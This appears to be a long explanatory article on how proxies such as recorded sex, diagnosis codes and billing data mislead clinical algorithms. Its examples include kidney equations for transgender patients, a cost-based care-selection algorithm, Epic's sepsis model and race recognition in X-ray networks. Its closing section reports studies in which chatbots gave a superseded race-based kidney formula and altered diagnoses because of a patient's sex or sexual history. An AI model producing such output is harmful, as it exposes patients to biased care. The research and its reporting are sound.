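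*Glomerular filtration rate estimation in transgender and gender-diverse adults* (Turino Miranda, Dumanski and colleagues, 2024), a small study, tested the male and female versions of seven equations against measured GFR in 24 healthy adults who had taken hormones for at least three months. Estimates were less biased when the equations used gender identity for the 14 transgender women and, usually, sex assigned at birth for the 10 people taking testosterone. The result for people taking testosterone conflicts with the evidence above, which suggests that a transgender man should move to the male version of the equation as he gains muscle.

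The female version tended to fit both groups better. Using each group's median age and creatinine, the male version of the 2021 creatinine equation gives about 120 for both groups. The female version gives 98 for the transgender women and 90 for the group on testosterone, close to their median measured rates of 99 and 91.

The study does not establish that every transgender patient needs the female version. It had no cisgender comparison group, and the equation may give results that are too high for healthy young adults in general, which would make whichever version gives the lower number look better. In van Eeghen and colleagues' study, median measured rates were only 85 and 92 before participants took hormones. Turino Miranda and colleagues call their work exploratory and say the sample is too small for a definitive comparison.

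The choice mattered less when they used cystatin C, which was about as accurate with either entry as in equations that don't use sex. But hormones affect cystatin C too. The National Academies describe a study in which eGFR based on cystatin C rose by 7 units over a year in 260 transgender women and fell by 6 in 285 transgender men. *Embracing sex-specific differences in engineered kidney models* reports that these estimates came from a sex-neutral equation, so a switch of constants can't explain the changes. Measured GFR changed by less than half as much in van Eeghen and colleagues' shorter study. Some of the change in cystatin C may therefore reflect body composition, as Turino Miranda and colleagues suggest, though nobody has established this.

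### Patients who are not transgender

A correct entry for sex can also mislead doctors about cisgender patients. The kidney equation can overestimate kidney function in a frail old man and underestimate it in a muscular woman. Low testosterone is common among men on dialysis, so their hormone levels can also be far from what is typical for their recorded sex.

Patients recorded as "F" vary widely in ferritin as well as in oestrogen. Ferritin is typically lowest in women before the menopause, higher afterwards and highest in men, partly because menstruation uses up iron. A woman who has stopped menstruating after a hysterectomy may therefore have a ferritin level closer to an older woman's than to that of other women her age. Asking about her periods would be more useful here than knowing either her sex or her age.

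Some people are born with variations in sex traits, also called intersex traits, in which chromosomes, hormones or anatomy don't all follow the usual male or female pattern. The National Academies put their share of the population at up to 1.7%, and Albert and Delano cite estimates of 1.7% to 4%. Someone with complete androgen insensitivity, for example, has XY chromosomes and internal testes, but their cells can't respond to testosterone. They usually have a female body and an "F" on the birth certificate.

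Such a person may have as much testosterone in their blood as a typical man, but the level would be a poor guide to how much muscle they have, because their muscles can't respond to the hormone. A formula that used hormone level instead of sex would therefore still rely on a proxy.

### Three errors in research data

The woman's doctors could ask her what the entry in her record meant, but researchers who train models on thousands of records usually can't ask the patients. Albert and Delano describe three mistakes that often result.

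They call the first *sex confusion*, the failure to work out what the sex field in a particular dataset contains. One machine-learning model predicted who would contract HIV, so that clinics could offer them preventive drugs. Male sex was among its six most predictive inputs, and the model identified no cases among patients listed as female. Its developers thought a model for females might suit transgender women best. But some transgender women are recorded as "M", so it is unclear which bodies or experiences the result describes.

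*Sex obsession* is the belief that sex, usually sex assigned at birth, is the most relevant variable for almost any purpose. Researchers studying people who developed heart disease unusually young wanted to measure the effects of gender separately from those of sex, but they built their gender score by using many variables to predict each patient's sex. Albert and Delano object that this method assumes everyone is cisgender and nobody has intersex traits.

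*Sex/gender slippage* means treating sex and gender as interchangeable. A 2017 study predicted suicide attempts from hospital records and reported that "gender" was a significant factor. The hospital system had only begun to collect gender identity that year, so the researchers had almost certainly used a sex field. The distinction matters here because transgender people have a much higher risk of suicide, and the model could not identify them.

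These errors are most harmful when researchers attribute a result to hormones or social roles, or when another hospital uses the model. Albert and Delano recommend that researchers state who entered the data and whether the available fields changed during the study. They say sex is "more like 'family history' than it is like 'age'", because sex and family history both need interpretation.

### Is sex assigned at birth the safest default?

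There is a reasonable case for using sex assigned at birth in every formula. It doesn't change when someone updates their documents, so it would have prevented the false alarm about the woman's kidneys. It suits transgender people who have not taken hormones, because their muscle and haemoglobin have not been altered by treatment. It also usually indicates whether someone has a prostate. NHS Lothian's *Laboratory tests with gender-specific reference ranges (excluding hormones)* (2020) recommends it as the default for transgender patients, but acknowledges that the evidence is poor. The one exception is haematocrit, the proportion of blood made up of red cells, for which patients on testosterone get the male range.

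That exception applies more widely, because testosterone also changes muscle and creatinine. Sheikh, Javed and Dunn (2021), in *Transgender Person and Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV*, describe a 58-year-old transgender man who asked for an HIV prevention drug that required an eGFR of at least 60. During 15 months on testosterone, his creatinine had risen from 0.9 to 1.2. The clinic used his sex assigned at birth, calculated an eGFR of 52 and refused the prescription. The male version of the formula gave 69. With his earlier creatinine, even the female version would have given about 70.

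His urine test and kidney ultrasound showed nothing wrong, so the refusal was probably a mistake. But nobody measured his GFR, and in Turino Miranda and colleagues' study the female version fitted people on testosterone better. If his true rate was below 60, using the male version would have exposed him to a drug that the guidelines advised against. Sheikh and colleagues don't claim to settle which result was right, and they call for studies that test the equations in transgender people.

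Sex assigned at birth is less informative about people who took puberty blockers and then hormones as teenagers, because they may never have developed the muscle or heart size typical of that sex. For people with intersex traits, the recorded sex may reflect little more than how their genitals looked at birth.

Sex assigned at birth is therefore a sensible fallback when a doctor knows nothing about a patient's hormones or surgery. For calculations, it is probably safer than an administrative marker that can change overnight. But once a doctor knows that a patient has taken testosterone for a year, sticking with the fallback ignores better information. How much this matters depends on the test, and the evidence for switching ranges is strong for haemoglobin, newer for troponin and still contradictory for eGFR.

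### Reporting both results

Software can make matters worse by giving no result at all. Yale New Haven Health's *Project removes test results roadblock for transgender, gender-diverse patients* explains that Epic, its electronic record system, produced no eGFR unless a patient's record said "male" or "female". In July 2023 the hospital group began adding a note to explain the missing result, and patients complained. Radiologists, who use eGFR to judge whether the contrast dye for a scan might harm the kidneys, had trouble too. Doctors now see two results for these patients, labelled "eGFR male" and "eGFR female".

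The University of Iowa's laboratory suppresses sex-specific reference ranges when a patient's recorded gender identity differs from their legal sex, according to the journalist Charna Albert. The doctor still gets the measurement but has to decide whether it is normal. This avoids flagging a normal result as abnormal, but a busy doctor may miss a result that is abnormal for anyone.

In 2023 the American Association for Clinical Chemistry and the National Kidney Foundation recommended calculating both the male and female eGFR values for transgender, non-binary and intersex people, whether or not they take hormones. If either value crosses a threshold for treatment, the doctor should consider the patient's muscle mass, hormones and gender identity before deciding. In 2024 the National Academies doubted that this was common practice yet.

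At a creatinine of 0.9 or more, the female result is three quarters of the male one. The two results therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 60 only if the male result is between 60 and 80. For a threshold of 30, the range is 30 to 40. Outside these ranges, the doctor can act without deciding which result is right. Within them, a cystatin C test or a direct measurement of GFR is most likely to be worth its cost.

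When no better test is available, the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Cheung and colleagues discuss a 68-year-old transgender woman who needed a heart scan with contrast dye. Her eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, was 45 or 60 depending on which sex the formula used. They advised giving her extra fluids to protect her kidneys if either result called for them, because the fluids carry much less risk than kidney damage.

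The National Academies recommend a similar rule for disability claims in the United States, where applicants can meet the criteria with an eGFR of 20 or less and certain complications. For applicants who have ever taken gender-affirming hormones, the recommended rule uses the lowest eGFR on record, so someone with results of 25 and 19 would meet the kidney function requirement. Using the lower value errs in the applicant's favour here, but it was the reason the man who wanted the HIV drug was refused.

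## What goes wrong when a diagnosis code or a bill stands in for illness?

Reception staff can record a patient's race or sex whether or not the patient is ill, but a diagnosis code requires several steps. The patient gets an appointment, and a doctor suspects the disease, tests for it and writes the result in a note. A coder then translates the note into an ICD code, and the billing office puts the code on a claim to the insurer. If any step fails, the record of a patient with the disease looks the same as that of someone without it.

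In an invented example, 100 people in each of two districts have diabetes. In the first district, 90 of them see a doctor, doctors test 90% of those, and coders record 95% of the confirmed cases, which gives 77 codes. In the second, where clinics are scarce, 60 see a doctor, doctors test 80% of those, and coders again record 95% of the confirmed cases, which gives 46. A model trained on the codes would learn that diabetes is 40% less common in the second district, even though every code is correct.

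Payment rules affect the codes too. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, point out that the code for a visit may reflect reimbursement policy more than the patient's reason for coming. They cite research showing that financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new depression diagnoses. Presumably much of that increase came from doctors looking for depression more actively. The date on a code is also misleading, because it is the date of diagnosis, and the disease may have started years earlier.

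Doctors also test sicker people far more often. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Those classed as severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those classed as healthiest. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore study unusually sick people, and one who treats a missing result as normal will sometimes miss an abnormality that nobody tested for.

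These distortions cause different problems depending on whether developers use the record as a model's target or as one of its inputs.

### A programme that chose patients by cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product at a large teaching hospital. The product used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost in the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

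The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain this gap. The researchers suggest that problems with transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination may contribute to it.

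To measure the effect on selection, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which is not available when a model makes its prediction, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a new model would do.

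The researchers also trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, again without race, changing only the target.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

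Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those with the highest risk scores, but made the cost forecast less accurate. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on their measure.

Doctors did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who eventually enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if people had been picked at random from those with similar scores.

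Cost was a defensible target because the programme was partly meant to save money, and it would be the right target for planning an insurer's budget. Obermeyer and colleagues also checked their count of chronic conditions against measurements, since a count based on diagnosis codes could be questioned. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 points higher than White patients, along with worse blood sugar and more severe anaemia.

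Coots and colleagues call this problem "label bias", after the machine-learning term for the target. They describe a similar worry about models that choose people for lung cancer screening by predicting how many years of life it would add. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, so such a model may give them less priority for reasons unrelated to how well screening works.

### Sepsis models trained on bills

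Diagnosis codes are particularly poor at identifying sepsis, the life-threatening response to infection. In *Performance of bedside tools for predicting infection-related mortality*, only 27 of 347 hospital admissions with sepsis had a sepsis code. Counting any infection code as well identified 70% of them, but also included about a third of the patients without sepsis. The systematic review *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis* includes a Swedish study in which codes identified between 17% and 53% of cases in intensive care, depending on the ICD edition and the rules for counting a case.

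Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use, trained its first sepsis model on billed cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the physician Karandeep Singh criticises how Epic defined sepsis, because hospitals bill for it in different ways and because Epic dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

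Epic reported a C statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients, of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. Singh and colleagues used a clinical definition of sepsis in 38,455 hospital stays and found 0.63. (MedCity News (2021) misreported this as 63% of patients classified correctly.) The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. It flagged patients whom doctors had not already treated promptly in only 7% of the sepsis cases. Singh attributed the difference between the two C statistics to how each side defined sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled data on 922,754 patients and found 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

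In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model could predict sepsis before doctors suspected it. Across 77,582 hospital stays, the C statistic was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

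Those orders came before the formal criteria in 85% of sepsis cases, and models like this one can use treatments as inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the model then alerts the doctor to the sepsis they already suspected. Some of the drop may instead occur because less information is available about a patient early in a stay. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the model. That could also be true if an alert sometimes prompts a doctor who has ordered a test to act on it sooner.

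These results are for the first version of Epic's model, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025. Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. Its C statistic was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the new version does seem to add information. Epic also changed the type of model and let each hospital tune it on local data, so the improvement can't all be credited to a better target.

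The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The evaluation also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital, because the patients met the criteria within an hour and had no blood count by then. Epic advises against relying on scores in that situation.

A target based on a clinical definition instead of bills still depends partly on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would count as not having had it. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts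 of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the onset time defined by Sepsis-3, so a model that predicted that time perfectly could still be late.

### When the record is an input

The best-known example of a misleading input is from the 1990s, when American researchers trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to help decide who could safely be treated at home. One model produced rules that people could read, including a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than the others, because doctors considered asthma so dangerous that they sent patients who had it straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and colleagues retold the story in a 2015 paper.

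Suppose that 20% of patients with asthma would die with ordinary care and 5% die in intensive care, while 10% of other patients die. (These numbers are invented.) A model correctly predicts a 5% risk for the next patient with asthma, as long as the hospital keeps sending these patients to intensive care. If the hospital uses the prediction to send them home instead, their risk rises to 20% or more. Correcting the records wouldn't help, because the recorded diagnoses and outcomes are accurate. Deleting asthma from the model would help only partly, because the model would then treat these patients as average when their risk is higher. The developers needed data on asthma patients who did not get intensive care, but the hospitals had almost none because doctors had rightly sent nearly all of them there.

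The team had also built a neural network that was more accurate than the model with readable rules. They decided against using it on patients, because it had probably learned the same thing about asthma and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

Laboratory test records also reflect what doctors think. Agniel and colleagues studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006 and tried to predict who would be alive three years later. For each of 272 tests, they compared the result with the circumstances of the test, such as the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous one. For 174 tests, at least one of these improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. In 118 of those 174, the circumstances predicted survival better than the result did.

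For example, among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived three years. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with a high one survived that long. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient. Having a test can also be a good sign. Patients who had cholesterol tests, which are common in routine check-ups, were more likely than others to survive.

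Agniel and colleagues object to treating the hour of a blood test as noise to be cleaned away, because it holds real information about how ill people are. They are right for an insurer forecasting deaths in the same two hospitals. The hour is less useful at the bedside, where the doctor already knows why the test was ordered at 4 am. It is also unreliable where testing routines differ or change. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests from 6 am to 4 am to suit the laboratory, a model that relied on the hour would start predicting more deaths among the same patients.

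The study looked at one kind of test at a time in simple models, so it doesn't show how much a modern model with hundreds of inputs depends on the timing of tests. Developers can measure that directly. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* presents a newer model and lists doctors' suspicions and the more frequent testing of sicker patients among its sources of bias. It also includes control analyses of how much the testing pattern contributes to the predictions.

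### Inferring gender from codes

In all these cases, developers use administrative records as evidence about the body. Researchers also use medical codes as evidence of gender identity. Studies of transgender people's health need participants, but few records state a patient's gender identity. Gronsbell and colleagues reviewed 20 algorithms that try to identify transgender patients by searching records for diagnosis codes, hormone prescriptions, operations, keywords in notes, or combinations such as a male gender marker with vulvar cancer.

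Many of the algorithms have excellent published accuracy, but the checks were often weak. In 11 of the 20 studies, researchers reported only how many of the people flagged were correctly flagged, which doesn't show how many people the algorithm missed. Most studies compared the result with a manual review of the same records, so neither the algorithm nor the reviewer could identify people whose records had no information about their gender.

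Only two studies compared an algorithm's results with what patients said about themselves. At Fenway Health, a Boston clinic that specialises in care for sexual and gender minorities, the algorithm found 87% of transgender and gender-diverse patients, and 89% of its flags were correct. Among 1.5 million American veterans, an algorithm based on diagnosis codes found 34% of those who described themselves as transgender or gender diverse, and 48% of its flags were correct, which means about 37 wrong flags for every 34 correct ones. The veterans comparison is uncertain because some veterans with a relevant code may have kept their identity off the form for fear of stigma.

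The codes themselves cause some of the errors. In 2017 the meaning of code F64.1 changed from gender identity disorder to "dual role transvestism", so many transgender adults' records now show a diagnosis that nobody made. Some patients ask doctors not to enter a code because they are on a parent's insurance. Others never seek medical treatment related to their gender, so an algorithm that searches for treatment can't find them. Comparing the sex and gender fields did no better at one Boston hospital group, where every patient flagged only because those fields disagreed was cisgender.

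A false match makes a study's results less accurate, but a match written into a patient's own record could do more harm. About a quarter of respondents to a 2022 survey of transgender Americans had not told their healthcare providers about their gender. If a hospital wrote an algorithm's guess into their records, the guess would either be wrong or disclose something they had chosen to keep private. Such algorithms seem defensible for assembling a research group, with a check on each person, but not for filling in an empty identity field.

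### Reading the notes instead

If codes lose information, one remedy is to go back to the doctor's notes. The usual standard for checking codes is chart review, in which trained people read the whole record. This is too slow for a hundred thousand patients, but language models can now do some of the reading.

CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis* reports that a language model extracted signs and symptoms from the notes of 93,674 patients. Compared with a physician's review of records, the model was 99.3% accurate, but it found only 69.7% of the symptoms the physician found, and 68.4% of those it reported were correct. Accuracy was so high because any one symptom is absent from most notes. The figures imply that only about 1% of the possible symptoms were present, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been about 99%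 accurate.

The model's output was still useful for sorting patients into groups. The common symptoms formed seven clusters that matched the sites of infection in the discharge codes, such as the urinary tract or the skin. But an error rate of about three in ten is too high for deciding whether one patient had a fever.

The only machine-learning algorithm in Gronsbell and colleagues' review also used clinical notes. In a sample of 200 charts, it found 97% of the transgender and gender-diverse patients, and 99% of the patients it flagged were correctly identified. But the researchers had drawn the sample from records that already contained relevant keywords, which made the task much easier than searching a whole hospital's files.

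Better reading of clinical notes can recover what a coder left out, but not what the doctor never asked or wrote down. In the two-district example, it would restore the 5% of confirmed cases that coders missed. The second district would then have 48 recorded cases, and the other 52 people with diabetes would still have no recorded diagnosis.

### When a code is good enough

Codes are a sound target for predicting something administrative, such as next year's claims. They are also useful for listing possible cases for someone to check. They are less suitable for counting cases without a check, even when few people without the illness receive the code. In *Performance of bedside tools*, only 2.5% of patients without sepsis had a sepsis code, but 15 of the 42 admissions with a sepsis code did not involve sepsis.

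For comparisons between groups, whether the codes miss the same share of cases in each group matters more than how many they miss. If codes find half the cases in each of two groups, and few of the codes are false, the counts are too low but the ratio between them is right. If they find 80% in one group and 40% in the other, the first will appear to have twice as much illness even if both are equally sick. Researchers can check for this by reviewing a random sample of charts from each group, including patients without the code, and by directly testing some people whose illness may be missing from their charts too.

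The diagnosis codes that Obermeyer and colleagues used to count chronic conditions were adequate for their purpose. The codes certainly missed some illness, but blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, and a model trained on the counts selected sicker patients than one trained on cost.

A diagnosis code used as an input needs to keep the same meaning wherever and whenever the model is used, and the hospital has to consider whether acting on the prediction will change the care that the prediction depends on. Asthma would have been a good input for forecasting how many pneumonia patients would die that winter, and became dangerous only when the same forecast was going to be used to decide who went home.

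## Do models use race and sex even when nobody supplies them?

Deleting race or sex from a model's inputs may not remove that information, because other inputs can carry it. Medical images can carry information about race, for example, even though radiologists can't tell a patient's race by looking at a chest X-ray.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone. On chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, the C statistics (called AUCs in imaging papers) were 0.96 to 0.98. The C statistic for mammograms was lower, at 0.81.

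To find out how the networks did this, the researchers tested the obvious explanations one at a time.

| Information available to the model | C statistic for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, removed | 0.94 to 0.96 |
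| Chest X-rays with no sign of disease | 0.94 |

Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine also identified race well. One ninth of an X-ray was usually enough to identify it. The networks could still do so after the researchers filtered some images until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were X-rays.

However, a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group scored only 0.75, though balancing the groups may also have left it with less training data.

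This doesn't make race a biological cause. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and the networks learned to predict which category patients had chosen. Any difference that correlates with the category can help the networks predict it, whether the difference comes from inheritance, diet, working conditions or the way a hospital takes its X-rays.

Near-perfect recognition doesn't require large differences between bodies either. In the earlier example, the averages of M in groups A and B were one standard deviation apart, so M alone would distinguish the groups with a C statistic of 0.76. Eight independent measurements with gaps of that size would together give 0.98, about as good as the X-ray networks, but knowing a patient's group label would still predict their M no better than before.

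### What the networks may be picking up

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) found partial clues by altering chest X-rays to show experts what changed a network's prediction of race. As the prediction moved towards Black, the bones became more conspicuous and the collarbones sat lower. According to the paper, such findings may reflect social differences, including unequal diagnosis of lung disease.

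The way staff take the X-ray also affects how well a model can recognise race. In that paper's data, staff took 76% of white patients' frontal X-rays and 69% of Black patients' from front to back, a view hospitals often use for patients who are too ill to stand. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite research that found the view to be a major contributor to race recognition. They also cite a study that predicted race from only the number of pixels in each shade of grey.

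*RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of white and Asian patients, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors like these. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well but race less accurately, and their race predictions were unreliable at another institution. Similar problems could affect tissue samples, for which *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) lists staining, scanning and the mix of cases as possible sources of demographic information. There is still no complete explanation of how networks recover race, which a review from August 2026, *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, calls "unexplained".

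### Do disease models use what they can recognise?

Gichoya's networks were trained to predict race, but a network trained to find disease may make little use of it. Researchers test this by freezing a disease model and training a small classifier to predict race from its internal features, the numbers it computes from each image. In Sutariya and Petersen's disease model, the C statistic for race was only 0.64. Even when the features contain information about race, the model may not use it in its diagnoses.

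In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of chest X-ray models and compared how much demographic information each contained with how unequal its errors were. Models that contained more tended to be less fair. For fluid around the lungs, for example, how well a model's features predicted race had a correlation of 0.71 with the racial gap in missed cases. This correlation can't prove that the models used race, but it makes it more likely that they did.

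The team then tried training methods that remove demographic shortcuts, meaning correlations with age, sex or race that help a model score well but have no clinical basis. In one ordinary model for detecting enlarged hearts, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. These methods could close that gap with little loss of accuracy on data from the same hospital. For some tasks, though, fairer models gave less reliable probabilities for some groups than for others.

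The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic group, the models that were fairest at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. One model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared men and women at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

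Models selected for containing the least demographic information gave better results at new hospitals than models selected for being the fairest where they were trained. But Yang and colleagues don't recommend removing all demographic information. Sex, for instance, is a cause of breast cancer, and a model should rely on it as far as its real effect justifies.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. It was about as accurate as radiologists overall, but its rates of missed disease differed more between men and women, and between Black and white patients, than radiologists' rates did. The model also raised the fewest false alarms in the groups where it missed disease most often.

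That pattern suggests a problem with the cut-off. If a model gives both ill and healthy members of one group lower disease scores, a shared cut-off will miss more of that group's illness and raise fewer false alarms. This can happen even if the model ranks patients equally well within every group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reanalyses earlier studies and traces the differences to the shared cut-off. It reports that in one Boston dataset, the rate of wrongly cleared X-rays differed by 12.2 points between groups, when chance would account for only 2 to 4. At Stanford, a 5-point difference in the share of clear X-rays a model recognised was not statistically significant.

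It is also hard to tell a shortcut from real biology. A common test is to erase age and sex from a model's internal features and measure how much worse its diagnoses become. If they do get worse, the model may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased. But ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, so erasing the signs of age may also erase signs of glaucoma.

*Shortcut or Overlap* (Sharma, 2026) separates these explanations by pairing each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age. Age and sex no longer predict who is ill within the pairs, so if the model was using them as a shortcut, erasing them should not make its diagnoses worse. If the disease and ageing look alike, erasing age should still make the diagnoses worse.

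Sharma tested six models on eye photographs and chest X-rays. Erasing age and sex reduced accuracy in every setting, by up to 0.09 on the C statistic. After matching on age and sex, no loss was larger than 0.005, the smallest the test can reliably detect, so the best explanation is that the models used age and sex as shortcuts. One glaucoma dataset had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well as age. For enlarged hearts, matching on age alone left a small loss that seemed to reflect biology, but matching on sex as well removed it.

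The conclusion is less certain for the eye photographs. When Sharma deliberately added a disease signal that overlapped with age, erasing age and sex reduced performance by 0.081 before matching but only 0.004 afterward. The test could therefore miss a real overlap in these photographs.

In the dataset with 79 pairs, the healthy people were younger than the patients, so a model could achieve good accuracy partly by detecting signs of age. Further training on that dataset nearly doubled how closely one model's glaucoma score followed age in healthy eyes. The model's accuracy stayed the same, so developers who checked only accuracy would have missed the change.

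*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) tested race, which Sharma did not, by training models on deliberately unbalanced data to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. It found that models can use both race and sex as shortcuts, but such an experiment can't show how often they do so with ordinary hospital data.

Cropping chest X-rays to the lungs is a simple way to remove some of the clues to a patient's race. In Sutariya and Petersen's tests at a second hospital, cropping reduced the C statistic for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. The average difference in diagnostic accuracy between racial groups fell slightly at that hospital but rose slightly at the original one, so the benefit for patients is uncertain.

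### When a language model supplies the missing label

Language models work with written cases, which may state a patient's race and sex, imply them or leave them out. The models make at least three kinds of error: they assume a race or sex that nobody gave, change their answer because of one that is irrelevant, and draw the wrong conclusion about the patient's body from one that is relevant.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that chatbots repeat race-based formulas. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each, between May and August 2023. When they asked how to calculate eGFR, without mentioning race, ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes gave a race-based equation that American kidney specialists had replaced in 2021. The chatbots brought race into their answers about lung capacity only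 when the question described a Black man or woman.

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what four models assume about a patient's sex. Clinicians wrote 50 short cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. The researchers removed every reference to sex and required each model to answer "male" or "female", ten times per case. They then repeated the test but let the models decline to answer. Finally, they stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses.

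| Result | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "female", all cases | 70% | 59% | 36% | 61% |
| Psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Endocrinology | 95% | 100% | 65% | 60% |
| Lung medicine | 5% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Cardiology and urology | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Declined to name a sex when allowed | 100% | 84% | 80% | 58% |
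| Diagnosis lists with different contents for men and women | 78% | 66% | 58% | 58% |

The specialty figures are less striking than they look because the 50 cases covered 44 specialties. Most specialties had only one case, so a rate of 100% may mean ten identical answers to that case.

Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that real differences in disease rates can't explain such uniform answers, since depression and anxiety are only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women. But if two thirds of patients with a condition are women, someone who has to guess each patient's sex will be right most often by always answering "female". The answers show which sex the models associate with each case, but not that the models would assume a sex without being asked, and most declined to name one when they were allowed to.

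### When an irrelevant label changes the answer

The last row of the table concerns a more serious error, because a changed list of diagnoses could affect a patient's care. The changes were mostly small. The average overlap between the male and female lists ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o mini to 0.78 for Gemini. Two lists of five that share four diagnoses score 0.67, so on average about one diagnosis in five differed, or fewer.

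Chance probably accounts for some of this too. Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how random their answers are. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the overlap between GPT-4o mini's male and female lists from 0.76 to 0.50. The researchers compared only male lists with female ones, so it is unclear how much two sets of answers about the same man would have differed.

*Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer example. The researchers gave Claude 3 Haiku notes on a man with a runny nose and a cough. The notes also mentioned that he had several male partners. The model cited his sexual history as a reason to consider Covid and suggested checking for sexually transmitted infections. The reviewers found no medical reason for either.

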